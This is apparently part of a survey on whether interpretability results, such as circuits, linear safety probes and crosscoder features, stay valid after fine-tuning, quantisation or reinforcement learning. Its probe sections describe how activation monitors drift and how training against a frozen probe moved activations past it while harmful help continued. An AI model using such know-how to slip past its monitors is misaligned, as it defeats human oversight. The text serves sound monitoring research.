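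The edges that survived were important. Disabling them reduced accuracy on the indirect-object task to 28%, whereas disabling the same number of other edges in the circuit left it at about 92%. But a surviving edge does not necessarily carry the same information as before. Kong and colleagues projected the outputs of the strongest components onto the vocabulary to see which words they favoured. Representative components for the indirect-object task favoured names such as "Dan" and "Ben" in Qwen, but words such as "Browser" and "Kremlin" in Dream. Such projections are only a rough guide to what a component does, but these results are a reason not to assume that a surviving edge serves the same function in both models.

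The study can't identify which part of the conversion caused the changes, because the training objective, the data and the direction in which the model can read all changed together. It also uses only prompts that both versions answered correctly, about 20% of the Countdown problems, so it describes how the models succeed and leaves out problems the model could no longer solve after conversion.

### When training strengthens a circuit

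Training on the circuit's own task might seem more likely to change the circuit, since every example runs through it. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) tested this in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, using the 26-head indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. They fine-tuned the model on correct sentences of the same type for up to 100 epochs (passes through the data) and searched for the circuit again at several points.

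They report the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong names, for the full model and for the newly found circuit. They also report how far the original circuit's gap differed from the new circuit's. If the original circuit was always weaker, as their description implies, subtracting this difference from the new circuit's gap gives the original circuit's performance on its own.

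| Epochs | Full model's gap | Original circuit's gap | Share of the full model's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.56 | 3.10 | 87% |
| 1 | 6.32 | 5.02 | 79% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 9.30 | 80% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 13.78 | 89% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.08 | 98% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.24 | 98% |

The original circuit became much stronger and by the end accounted for nearly all of the model's performance. As with Goat-7B, the circuit's share dipped early on even though the circuit was improving. The extra strength had little practical use, since a gap of 3.56 already makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one, and the model was almost always right before the extra training began.

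Chhabra and colleagues found several sources of the increase. Existing heads performed their original functions more effectively. For example, head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, attended less to the repeated name and wrote the correct name more strongly into the residual stream. Some new heads began performing the same functions. Negative name movers, which lower the score of the correct name, also grew stronger, although this works against the task.

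Head 10 in layer 10 had been a backup name mover, but after three epochs of fine-tuning it behaved like an ordinary name mover, and its direct contribution to the right answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Anyone relying on the earlier circuit analysis would wrongly classify it as a backup. This is a mild form of repurposing, and the original behavioural test could not have revealed it because the model's answers only got better.

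### When the training answers contradict the circuit

Chhabra and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the same kind of sentence with wrong answers. In one version, the wrong answer was a random name that had not appeared before. For example, "Mark gave flowers to" might be completed with "Stephanie" instead of the correct "Rebecca".

After three epochs, the model still gave the right answer to a prompt about John and Mary. But "Mary" scored 21.70 and "Elizabeth", which wasn't in the prompt, scored 21.40, so "Mary" was only about 1.35 times as likely. The name movers had lost their ability to copy the right name. Chhabra and colleagues traced this to the heads that normally suppress attention to the repeated name, which now suppressed attention to both names. A test that recorded only the top answer would have passed at this stage even though the mechanism had broken, but recording the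 margin would have shown that something was wrong.

In another version, the model was trained to answer with the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five epochs, the gap had gone from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now promoted the repeated name, and the negative name movers suppressed it instead of the originally correct name. The heads that had steered attention away from the repeated name still had some effect on the name movers, but disabling them no longer noticeably changed the answer.

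Most of the changes were in heads that already belonged to the circuit. Training did not build a separate mechanism to override the old one, whereas it did in the wrapper experiments of Jain and colleagues. The models, learning rates or tasks might explain the difference, but nobody has compared them directly.

When Chhabra and colleagues retrained the corrupted models on correct sentences, the original circuit came back stronger than before, and head 9 in layer 9 copied the right name again. They call this neuroplasticity. The recovery is consistent with corruption having left much of the old mechanism in place, but the same heads might also be the easiest to train for this task after corruption. A control model that had never learned the task would help distinguish these explanations. Chhabra and colleagues report the same pattern of strengthening, corruption and recovery for the later-year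 task. All this evidence comes from GPT-2 small, which has only about 124 million parameters.

### When the model has to learn the task

In the experiments described so far, the models could do at least part of the task before fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose mathematical tasks that the original model did badly. They used LoRA to fine-tune Pythia-1.4B. Before fine-tuning, the model got 47% right on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 100, 16% on continuing number sequences and 19% on finding least common multiples. With their largest standard LoRA adapter, all three figures rose to about 93% or more.

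They searched for a circuit at each of a series of checkpoints, keeping the 5% of edges with the highest estimated effect. To measure how much the circuit changed, they calculated

Δ = (1/n) Σₜ (number of changes from checkpoint t to t + 1) / S₀,

where n is the number of steps between checkpoints and S₀ is the size of the first circuit. They calculated it separately for edges and for nodes, which are the heads and MLP blocks. If a circuit starts with 1,000 edges, and 200 edges change in one step and 100 in the next, the rate is the average of 20% and 10%, or 15%.

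Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Most of the added and removed edges were in the middle layers, while the earliest layers changed little. The changes became smaller as training went on and accuracy levelled off. Wang, Hu and colleagues found the same pattern with two other parameter-efficient methods, with full fine-tuning, and in models of 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. They conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by reconnecting existing components.

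Part of the difference between edges and nodes comes from how changes are counted. A node leaves the circuit only when all its edges do. If a head has ten edges in the circuit and training replaces six of them with six others, that counts as twelve edge changes and no node changes, even though the head now exchanges information with mostly different components. A circuit with 5% of all edges also probably includes most of the model's heads, so the set of nodes has little room to change. The ratio of two or three therefore doesn't show that the components kept their functions.

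The rate also adds up the changes at every step, so an edge that leaves the circuit and later returns counts twice. A high rate could therefore come partly from edges near the 5% cutoff entering and leaving the circuit, or from circuit searches giving different results even on the same model.

The layers where edges changed most seem to be useful places to train, at least for some tasks, which is some evidence that the edge changes are more than noise. Wang, Hu and colleagues used the edge changes to choose five layers for larger LoRA adapters in a new training run. On addition and subtraction up to 300, the model reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. On number sequences, it reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7%. On multiplication and division, the difference was only half a point.

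### Why the results differ

Wang, Hu and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Prakash and colleagues and of Chhabra and colleagues, who found that old circuits gained some components. Wang and Hu's team attributes the difference to the difficulty of the tasks. The team's own models had to acquire an ability, whereas GPT-2 small could already identify indirect objects and Llama-7B could already track most objects.

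This explanation is plausible, and it affects what "the circuit before training" means. A circuit search looks for the parts of a model that reproduce its output, whether or not that output is correct. In a model that gets 16% of number sequences right, a faithful circuit is mostly a mechanism for producing wrong answers. Such a model has hardly any ability that could be verified, so comparing its circuit with that of a model that gets 93% right doesn't test whether a verified ability survived.

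The methods also differ in ways that would make Prakash's circuit look more stable even if the underlying changes were the same. Prakash and colleagues counted heads, while Wang, Hu and colleagues focused mainly on edges. When Prakash and colleagues ran the old circuit in a new model, they let the 72 heads exchange information in any way, so the connections between heads could have changed without lowering the score. Wang, Hu and colleagues also found high similarity before and after training when they compared lists of nodes, the measure closest to Prakash's.

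The experiments on GPT-2 small help to separate the effect of the model's existing competence from the effect of the training task. Chhabra and colleagues trained on the circuit's own task, as Wang, Hu and colleagues did, but the old circuit survived and strengthened because it already gave the answers that training rewarded. When they kept the same kind of sentence but changed the answers, the same heads lost or reversed their roles within a few epochs. So the subject of the training data may matter less than whether the old circuit gives the right answers for it, because gradient training changes a mechanism in response to errors, and a circuit that is already right produces few. The results of Kong and colleagues also fit this explanation, since computation moved most on tasks where reading in both directions offers a new way to get the answer.

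This remains a hypothesis because the studies used different models, tasks and search methods, and none varied the model's initial competence while keeping everything else the same.

*Beyond Static Interpretability* tests the related question of whether a circuit found before training shows which weights a new task will need. One experiment trained only the 20% of Mistral-7B's weights that an analysis had marked as important. Accuracy on arithmetic reached 56% when the analysis used the original model, 44% when the weights were chosen at random, and 99% when the analysis used a prediction of the trained model. On a set of logic problems, the analysis of the original model did no better than random choice. These results suggest that the weights that look important before training are often not the ones that matter for a new task. But fine-tuning all the weights reached only 16% on arithmetic,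 so the training settings may have been unusually unfavourable to some of the methods.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

The training method might also affect how much of a circuit survives. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning for teaching Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions. The circuit search gives each attention head a number between 0 and 1, which controls how much of the head's activation comes from an altered version of the prompt. The search then trains these numbers towards 0 or 1, which separates the heads in the circuit from the rest.

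The original model's circuit contained 297 of its 576 heads. The circuit found after reinforcement learning included about 68% of those heads, and the one found after supervised fine-tuning included about 52%. These percentages don't show how much of the circuit each method preserved, because each circuit contains around half of all the heads in the model, and an unrelated circuit of that size would include about half of the original circuit's heads by chance.

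If a search picks n of the 576 heads at random, each head in the original circuit has an n/576 chance of being picked, so the expected share of the original circuit that reappears is also n/576.

| Model | Heads in new circuit | Overlap expected by chance | Observed overlap | Heads above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 51% | 68% | about 49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 265 | 46% | 52% | about 18 |

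The overlap after supervised fine-tuning is only six points above what unrelated circuits would show. If heads were chosen at random, the number shared would typically vary by about 6 either way, so an excess of 18 is small but probably not due to chance. The overlap after reinforcement learning is about 17 points above chance, which is much stronger evidence of continuity. Circuit size alone explains about a third of the 16-point gap between the two methods, because the smaller circuit has less opportunity to overlap.

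According to the paper's description of its method, the reinforcement-learning model started from the supervised one. It had therefore already gone through supervised fine-tuning, the stage with 52% overlap, before it reached 68%. If those figures describe the same sequence of training, reinforcement learning brought back some of the original circuit rather than preserving it. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning may restore disrupted components. The comparison doesn't show what reinforcement learning would do if it started from the original model.

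The paper's other figures are hard to reconcile with this account. In a chart of overlap during training, both methods start at 100%. Supervised fine-tuning falls to 63.5% after one epoch and 59.0% after two, while reinforcement learning falls to 69.8% and then rises to 72.5%. Reinforcement learning keeps more heads in both the chart and the main result, but the main figures are different, at 52% for supervised fine-tuning and 68% for reinforcement learning.

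Even a clean result would not show whether circuit preservation explains why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. The paper traces circuits only for science questions, the subject the model was learning, but measures forgetting on other abilities, such as common sense, following instructions and writing code. The model with more circuit overlap on science questions also kept more of its other abilities, but with only two trained models, many other differences between them could account for that.

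The reinforcement-learning model in this paper kept more of its old abilities than the supervised model did, although its answers had moved further from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. This bears on the argument about KL divergence because, in this case at least, the divergence did not predict how much the model forgot.

### What these comparisons can detect

Each way of comparing circuits can miss some of the outcomes that matter to someone relying on an old finding.

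| Comparison | What a good result supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the old circuit alone in the new model | The circuit can still do the task | New roles, and whether the full model still relies on it |
| Search again and compare the two circuits | The same components or edges still matter | Changes in what a component does |
| Copy activations between the models | The receiving model can still use those values | Whether the component changed or only its inputs |

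Prakash and colleagues used all three kinds of comparison and also checked what information each group of heads carries, so theirs is the best-supported case of a specific circuit surviving fine-tuning. The overlap of heads in Qwen2.5-3B is much weaker evidence, because it comes from a single kind of comparison in which heads would often overlap by chance.

Nearly all these studies examine models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on a few tasks where the answer is often a single word or number. *Beyond Static Interpretability* includes models with 13 and 30 billion parameters, but its tests on them measure accuracy and running time and don't compare circuits before and after training.

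The choice of cases also biases these studies towards finding that circuits survive. Entity tracking held steady or improved in all of Prakash's models, performance in the Pythia models rarely fell once they had learned a task, and Kong and colleagues excluded every prompt that either version got wrong. Chhabra and colleagues followed a circuit as its ability collapsed, but they caused the collapse by training on wrong answers to the same kind of prompt. None of these studies traces the circuit for an ability the model lost while learning something unrelated, as usually happens in catastrophic forgetting.

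## Probes and features read from updated models: drift and new roles

Comparing circuits takes a new search or a new set of interventions for every update. Checking a probe is much cheaper. Someone trains the probe on the original model's activations, leaves it unchanged, and runs it on the updated model's activations for the same prompts. A linear probe gives each prompt x the score

s(x) = w · h(x) + b,

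where h(x) is the activation vector at a chosen layer, and w and b are the numbers learned when training the probe. If an update changes h(x) to h′(x), the score changes by w · (h′(x) − h(x)). Since w and b are fixed, any change in the scores must come from the activations. Only movement along w counts, however, so a probe can keep working even though the activations have moved a long way in other directions.

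If the old probe fails, researchers can train a new one on the updated activations. If the new probe works, the information is still there but has moved. If the new probe fails too, the update may have removed the information or put it somewhere this kind of probe can't read. Neither result shows whether the model uses the information.

Most studies evaluate probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

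### Quantisation and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, ran the largest test of this kind, on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes monitored harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and the difference between unsafe prompts and safe ones that merely sound alarming. The last monitor, which Duan calls the refusal monitor, used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts with pairs such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?".

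Some updates only quantised the model, storing its weights with fewer bits. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA on general instructions, safety or privacy, with the adapter either kept separate or merged into the weights. The rest used QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantised model. Duan tested each probe at six layers and trained it on five samples of the data, which gave 2,520 combinations, or cells.

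| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging the adapter made almost no difference, as expected.

The 2,520 cells provide much less evidence than 2,520 independent results would, because they cover only 84 combinations of model, monitor and update, and the merged adapters nearly duplicate the separate ones. But the gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is far too large for this to matter much. Quantisation is meant to preserve the model's function, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change it.

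The monitors differed just as much. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells for privacy, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. These figures include the quantised models, which make up a third of the cells and rarely caused a drop. For fine-tuned models alone, the privacy figure must be between 82% and 86%.

In most cases the information was still present but had moved. Duan trained new probes in 42 cells, and the median new probe recovered 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also repaired old probes without labels by running the same prompts through both models, fitting a linear map A from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to A h′(x) instead of h′(x). All 111 cells that needed repair met the lenient criterion of recovering at least half of the lost AUC, and the typical result was much better. Privacy probes returned to an AUC of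 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Fitting the map to shuffled pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repair depends on a real correspondence between the two models.

A linear map can undo a shift or rotation that all activations share, but it may not undo every kind of movement. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measured how a model's representations of people and other entities changed when it learned new facts. The representations moved together, but their positions relative to one another also changed, which is harder to correct with a single map.

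### Probes that survived a rotation

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found almost no loss in probe performance after much heavier training. He trained probes to detect unsafe prompts on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with its much larger R1 model.

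On XSTest, the change in AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, which Tsatsos never used for training, it ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The safety direction, which Tsatsos defined as the average activation on unsafe prompts minus the average on safe ones, still rotated by 17° to 35°. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts under distillation.

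A rotation of this size lowers the probe's AUC less than one might expect. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow two normal distributions with equal standard deviations, and their means are d standard deviations apart. The AUC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If the safety direction rotates by an angle θ away from the probe and nothing else changes, the separation falls to d cos θ. At 30° the separation is 87% of its original value, which would lower an AUC of 0.93 only to about 0.90.

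The probes did even better than this on the distilled models, where they kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved. This is likely because part of the rotation was in directions at right angles to w, which don't affect the probe's output.

The same calculation helps explain why some of Duan's monitors were more fragile than others. A probe that starts near a perfect AUC can lose more separation before its AUC falls by 0.05. The table shows the simplified model's results for each monitor's median starting AUC.

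| Monitor | Median AUC before update | Rotation that would cost 0.05 | Cells that lost at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | 36° | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 38° | 36% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | 45° | 21% |
| Refusal (XSTest) | 0.993 | 50° | 8% |

The order is the same in the last two columns, so the fixed 0.05 cutoff probably accounts for some of the difference between monitors. It can't account for all of it, because the median loss, converted to separation, was roughly 31% for privacy and 8% for refusal. Duan suggests that personal information may occupy minor directions that training displaces easily, and notes that some of the adapters directly retrained how the model handles such information.

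### What might explain the disagreement

Tsatsos's and Duan's results disagree much less when compared on the same task. Tsatsos tested only probes for unsafe prompts and trained them on XSTest, the dataset used for Duan's most stable monitor. Duan also tested privacy and high-stakes probes.

Another experiment on XSTest found large losses, so the task isn't the whole explanation. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, on only 256 or 512 examples.

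| | Duan's refusal monitor | Tsatsos | Bakker and Louizos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Instruction-tuned | Base | Instruction-tuned |
| Training | Small adapters | Distillation or instruction tuning | Small adapters for refusal |
| Layers | Six fixed layers | Best layer on the base model | The same six layers as Duan |
| Change in AUC on XSTest | Median −0.001 to −0.010 in the repair tests | −0.011 to +0.027 | Average −0.048 to −0.098 |

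The amount of training doesn't predict the damage, since a few hundred refusal examples did more harm than 800,000 reasoning samples. The target of the training may matter more, because training a model to refuse changes how it responds to the distinction these probes read, whereas the reasoning samples mostly had other purposes. But Duan's safety adapter also trained refusal, and the XSTest probes survived it. So either the details of the training data and settings also matter, or the results differ because of how each study summarises them, since a collapse in one layer affects an average more than a median.

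Tsatsos chose the best layer for each probe, while Duan's six included some layers that nobody would choose for a real monitor. This probably explains little of the difference, because Tsatsos also applied a simpler reader, based on the safety direction alone, at every layer, and the worst average loss was only 0.030.

The position in the prompt is a more plausible explanation. Duan read the last token of a prompt formatted as a chat, where the model is about to begin its answer. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of text without chat formatting. Fine-tuning that changes how a model begins its answers could affect the position Duan read much more than the ones Tsatsos used. Nobody has tested this by moving the same probe between the two positions.

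A probe can also keep working after an update because it detects something superficial. On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, compared with 0.73 for a classifier given only the text. On the second set of prompts, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier scored 0.64. At least some of what the probes detect in the second set may be traces of alarming words, which any updated model is likely to keep representing. If such a probe still worked after an update, that would be weak evidence that a deeper concept of harm had survived.

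Tsatsos also looked at models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations were almost identical to those of the base models, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998, and AUC changed by at most 0.002. He rightly left them out of the main comparison, because testing a probe on a model that has barely changed can't show whether the probe survives change.

### Coordinates that depend on other examples

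Bakker and Louizos tested the ordinary probes as a baseline for a method meant to be more robust. They describe each activation by its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors, and train the probe on those angles. The angle between activations u and v is

arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)).

Suppose an activation is 40° from one anchor and 70° from another. If an update rotates everything, including the anchors, by 30°, those two angles stay the same, so a probe that uses them gives the same score. The main version of this method, called global, first joins the activations from several layers into one long vector.

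Global anchored probes lost 0.1 to 4.2 points of AUC (on a scale of 100) after the refusal training, while ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 9.8. The smaller loss doesn't seem to come from cancelling a shared rotation. In this test the anchors kept their activations from the original model, so a shared rotation would have changed the angles. When Bakker and Louizos recomputed the anchors in the updated model, the global probes did no better overall and sometimes did worse.

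The benefit may come from using several layers at once. On the 7-billion-parameter model, anchored probes that read a single layer lost more than ordinary probes, in the worst case 13 points compared with 8. The published tests don't include an ordinary probe trained on the same six layers together, which would be a useful comparison.

The method also allows transfer between separately trained models, though this can fail. Probes that predicted whether other models would solve a maths problem were close to guessing on GPT-OSS-20B, at 52%. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 79%. As in Duan's experiments, the transferred probes' failure didn't mean that the information was missing.

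### A good ranking with a bad threshold

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A monitor in use also needs a threshold for flagging prompts, and an update can make that threshold wrong without changing the order. Suppose a probe flags every prompt that scores above 0, and it scores three benign and three harmful prompts as follows.

| | Benign prompts | Harmful prompts | AUC | Benign flagged | Harmful flagged |
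|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | −3, −2, −1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All scores rise by 2.5 | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All scores fall by 2.5 | −5.5, −4.5, −3.5 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

This happens whenever training adds the same vector δ to every activation, because every score then changes by w · δ. The ranking is perfect in all three rows, but the monitor either flags most benign prompts or misses most harmful ones. Moving the threshold to 2.5 or −2.5 would eliminate these errors.

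Tsatsos seems to have found a real case. At the default threshold, his probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models, although AUC on that set changed by no more than 0.042. A general rise in the scores would explain this, but confirming it would also require knowing how many toxic prompts the probes flagged on the distilled models, which Tsatsos doesn't report.

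A monitor that must raise few false alarms can also deteriorate in a way that AUC only partly reflects. Duan measured the share of positive examples a probe caught when its threshold flagged 5% of negative ones. For high-stakes prompts, this share fell by a median of 7 points, while AUC fell by only 1.4. For privacy, it fell by 14 points, compared with 9 for AUC. The probes ranked examples near the threshold less accurately, so moving the threshold can't fully repair the monitor.

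### Training a model against a probe

In all these experiments, the activations moved as a side effect of training for something else. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports what happens when the probe's score is itself part of the training objective. The training penalises each token of the model's answer by

max(0, 1 + z),

where z is the probe's score and positive values indicate harmful or dishonest content. The penalty is zero once every score is −1 or lower.

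When the probe stayed frozen, the penalty fell to zero, but the models kept helping with harmful requests. Their score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much a model assists with such requests, stayed above 0.40. Training had moved the activations across the probe's boundary without removing the behaviour, so the old probe would no longer have detected it.

This is an extreme form of input drift in which the probe is the frozen part. In ordinary fine-tuning, much of the movement can be perpendicular to w, but here the objective rewards movement along w.

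Updating the probe after every training step gave a very different result. Two models gave substantially less harmful help. In a third, Qwen3-14B, the score on a test of honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. However, the models trained against harmfulness almost never refused outright. They often reinterpreted the request as something harmless or produced broken text, so their scores make the safety gains look more impressive than they are. The honesty training didn't have this problem.

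After this training, new linear probes could still detect harmfulness (AUC 0.85 to 0.90) and dishonesty (AUC 0.98 to 0.99) about as well as in the original models. So training against a probe didn't hide the property from every later probe, at least at this intensity. But it did make the original frozen probe useless as a check, and a good score from a probe used in training doesn't show that the model has improved.

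### What would establish a new role

A probe can show that information has moved, but not that a component has acquired a new function. A convincing case of silent repurposing would need three findings:

1. The component is the same one before and after the update. For a head or neuron this is easy to settle, but for a feature, which is a direction in activation space, it means showing that the two directions correspond.
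2. It still passes the old test, including any causal test that established its role.
3. On other inputs, ablating or patching it changes the model's answers after the update, although it didn't before.

The second finding explains why the repurposing goes undetected. If the component had lost its old role, repeating the old causal test would usually reveal the change.

The third needs care when the original model couldn't do the new task. Ablating any component before the update would have made little difference to performance on that task, so every component the updated model uses for it would seem to have a new role. Comparing a component's output on the new inputs in both models would help. If the output is the same, later layers have started using an old signal in a new way. If it has changed, the component's own computation or its inputs must have changed.

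Circuit comparisons don't quite show a component taking on a new role on new inputs. The backup head in GPT-2 small that became an ordinary name mover changed its role on the old inputs. Studies of changing edges suggest that fine-tuning changes which components exchange information, but they don't show what each component does afterward.

*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) describes something closer to repurposing in models fine-tuned to classify security threats. Fine-tuning can turn structure inherited from the original model into brittle rules based on particular indicators. These rules preserve accuracy on held-out examples but make the classifier easier to evade. Establishing repurposing would also require evidence that the same components kept their original role.

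### How crosscoders compare features

Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and writes each activation as a sum of a few of them. To look for change, they can apply the same dictionary to the model before and after training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does this across the checkpoints of a reinforcement-learning run. It defines a feature's drift as the change in its average activation and also tracks the share of examples on which the feature is active.

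A feature can take on a new role without changing its average strength or the share of prompts that activate it. Suppose a feature has strength 2 on all maths prompts and 0 on all history prompts, with equal numbers of each. If training reverses this, the average is still 1 and the feature is still active on half the prompts. Researchers therefore also have to compare which prompts activate the feature before and after training.

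A fixed dictionary can become outdated in the same way as a probe. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) found that during pre-training, feature directions keep moving even after the features' meanings have formed, and settle only late. Fine-tuning usually causes less drift, but results vary. Tsatsos cites earlier work in which a dictionary from the base version of Mistral-7B described the chat version almost as well as the chat version's own dictionary did. In the same work, a dictionary from Gemma v1 2B worked poorly.

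A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for both models together. It reads the activations of both on the same text and calculates a single strength fⱼ(x) for each feature j. It then reconstructs each model's activation with that model's own set of directions:

base activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ(base) + a constant vector
chat activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ(chat) + a constant vector

A feature is shared if its direction has about the same length in both models, and it looks new if that length is zero in the base model. Researchers first used this rule to identify features that fine-tuning had supposedly created.

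Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the rule is often wrong. The original training method keeps the description sparse with a penalty proportional to

fⱼ(x) · (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖),

and this penalty makes shared features look new in two ways.

In complete shrinkage, it removes a weak direction altogether. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.1 to the base model's, with f = 1 and a penalty of 0.2 per unit of length. The best length for the base direction minimises

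(0.1 − d)² + 0.2d,

and the answer is d = 0. The same calculation for the chat model gives 0.9. The feature now appears to exist only in the chat model, although the base model has it at a tenth of the strength.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder describes one shared concept with separate features for the two models. Suppose two features are active on the same inputs, one with a direction only in the base model and the other with a direction only in the chat model. The penalty for this pair is exactly the same as for one shared feature, so it does not favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

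### Correcting the artefacts

Minder and colleagues detect both errors with a method they call latent scaling. They calculate how much of a supposedly new feature would best fit the base model's activations, and divide that by the corresponding amount for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.1. To tell the two errors apart, they apply the calculation separately to what the crosscoder reconstructed and what it left out. Signs of the feature in the reconstruction indicate decoupling, and signs of it in the remainder indicate shrinkage.

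They tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the check. When they trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK instead, most of the features it labelled as chat-specific passed. BatchTopK replaces the penalty with a fixed budget of active features per batch, so two duplicate features use two places in the budget where one would do.

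Minder and colleagues also tested whether those features affect behaviour. They added chat-specific features to the base model's middle-layer activations and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the more chat-specific half of the selected features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions on the first few tokens of an answer, while the less specific half closed 6%.

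About 40% of the chat-specific features were active mainly on the special tokens that mark conversation turns. This fits the suggestion that a probe on the last token of a chat-formatted prompt is more exposed to fine-tuning, but it isn't a test of that suggestion.

Crosscoders also work poorly on narrow fine-tuning, which may change a model's behaviour a lot but its activations very little. Describing such a small change barely reduces a standard crosscoder's training loss, so it uses its features for what the models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the training objective that rewards correct prediction of the difference between the two models' activations. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that aren't shared, and only those features contribute to the prediction.

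Earlier researchers had fine-tuned ten models to have a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give reckless financial advice. The method found a feature that controlled the quirk in all ten, while the best earlier crosscoder succeeded in six. When the method compared two identical copies of a model, no feature stood out as belonging to one of them. This control matters because a method built to find differences might otherwise produce false ones.

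### Evidence that a feature's role has changed

Even with a corrected crosscoder, Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish features learned in chat training from older ones that have started to activate on different inputs. This is almost unavoidable because the crosscoder calculates only one strength fⱼ(x) for each feature, from both models together, and so doesn't record separately when the feature is active in each model.

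Kassem and colleagues provide the best evidence that fine-tuning can change when an existing direction is used. They added the directions they had found to the activations of the original models, a technique called steering. One fine-tuned model had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The original model rejected this claim but accepted it when steered. Steering along another direction made original models give harmful advice they otherwise wouldn't have. So the later layers could already respond to these directions before fine-tuning.

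The response to steering doesn't establish what the directions did in the original models. Adding a large vector to the activations can produce states that never occur in normal use, so the response may not reflect any previous role. In one case the effect was also much less specific in the original model: a direction linked to a fine-tuned preference for cats made it talk more about animals in general. No test showed that any of these directions had an identifiable function before fine-tuning and kept it afterward.

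In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should follow how existing features drift instead of looking mainly for new ones. According to Tsatsos's summary, they studied Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models and found that features from the base model remain relevant in the chat model but activate in different patterns. They describe this as repurposing. A new activation pattern is a good reason to suspect a new role, but showing that the feature has one would require an intervention on the inputs where it has become active.

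*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* also concludes that fine-tuning repurposes shared features, in this case for reasoning. As causal evidence, it reports that steering the base model with the relevant features improved performance by 3.46%. This suggests that the features could already help with reasoning before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may have strengthened an existing role more than it created a new one.

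There is therefore little direct evidence of silent repurposing. Several studies show that features become active in different contexts after an update, and a few show that these features affect behaviour. None follows a component with a verified role through an update, confirms that role again afterwards, and demonstrates a new second role. We can't infer much from this about how common repurposing is, because hardly anyone has run the experiment that would find it.

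## Proofs that cover updated weights

Unlike a probe or a patching experiment, a certificate is a proof that a property holds for every input, or every weight setting, in a stated set. Certificates for trained networks usually cover only one setting of the weights, but there are three ways to get one that covers an updated network:

- Before training, prove the property for a whole region of weights, then keep the weights inside that region.
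- After training, use the old proof as a guide to check the new weights more quickly.
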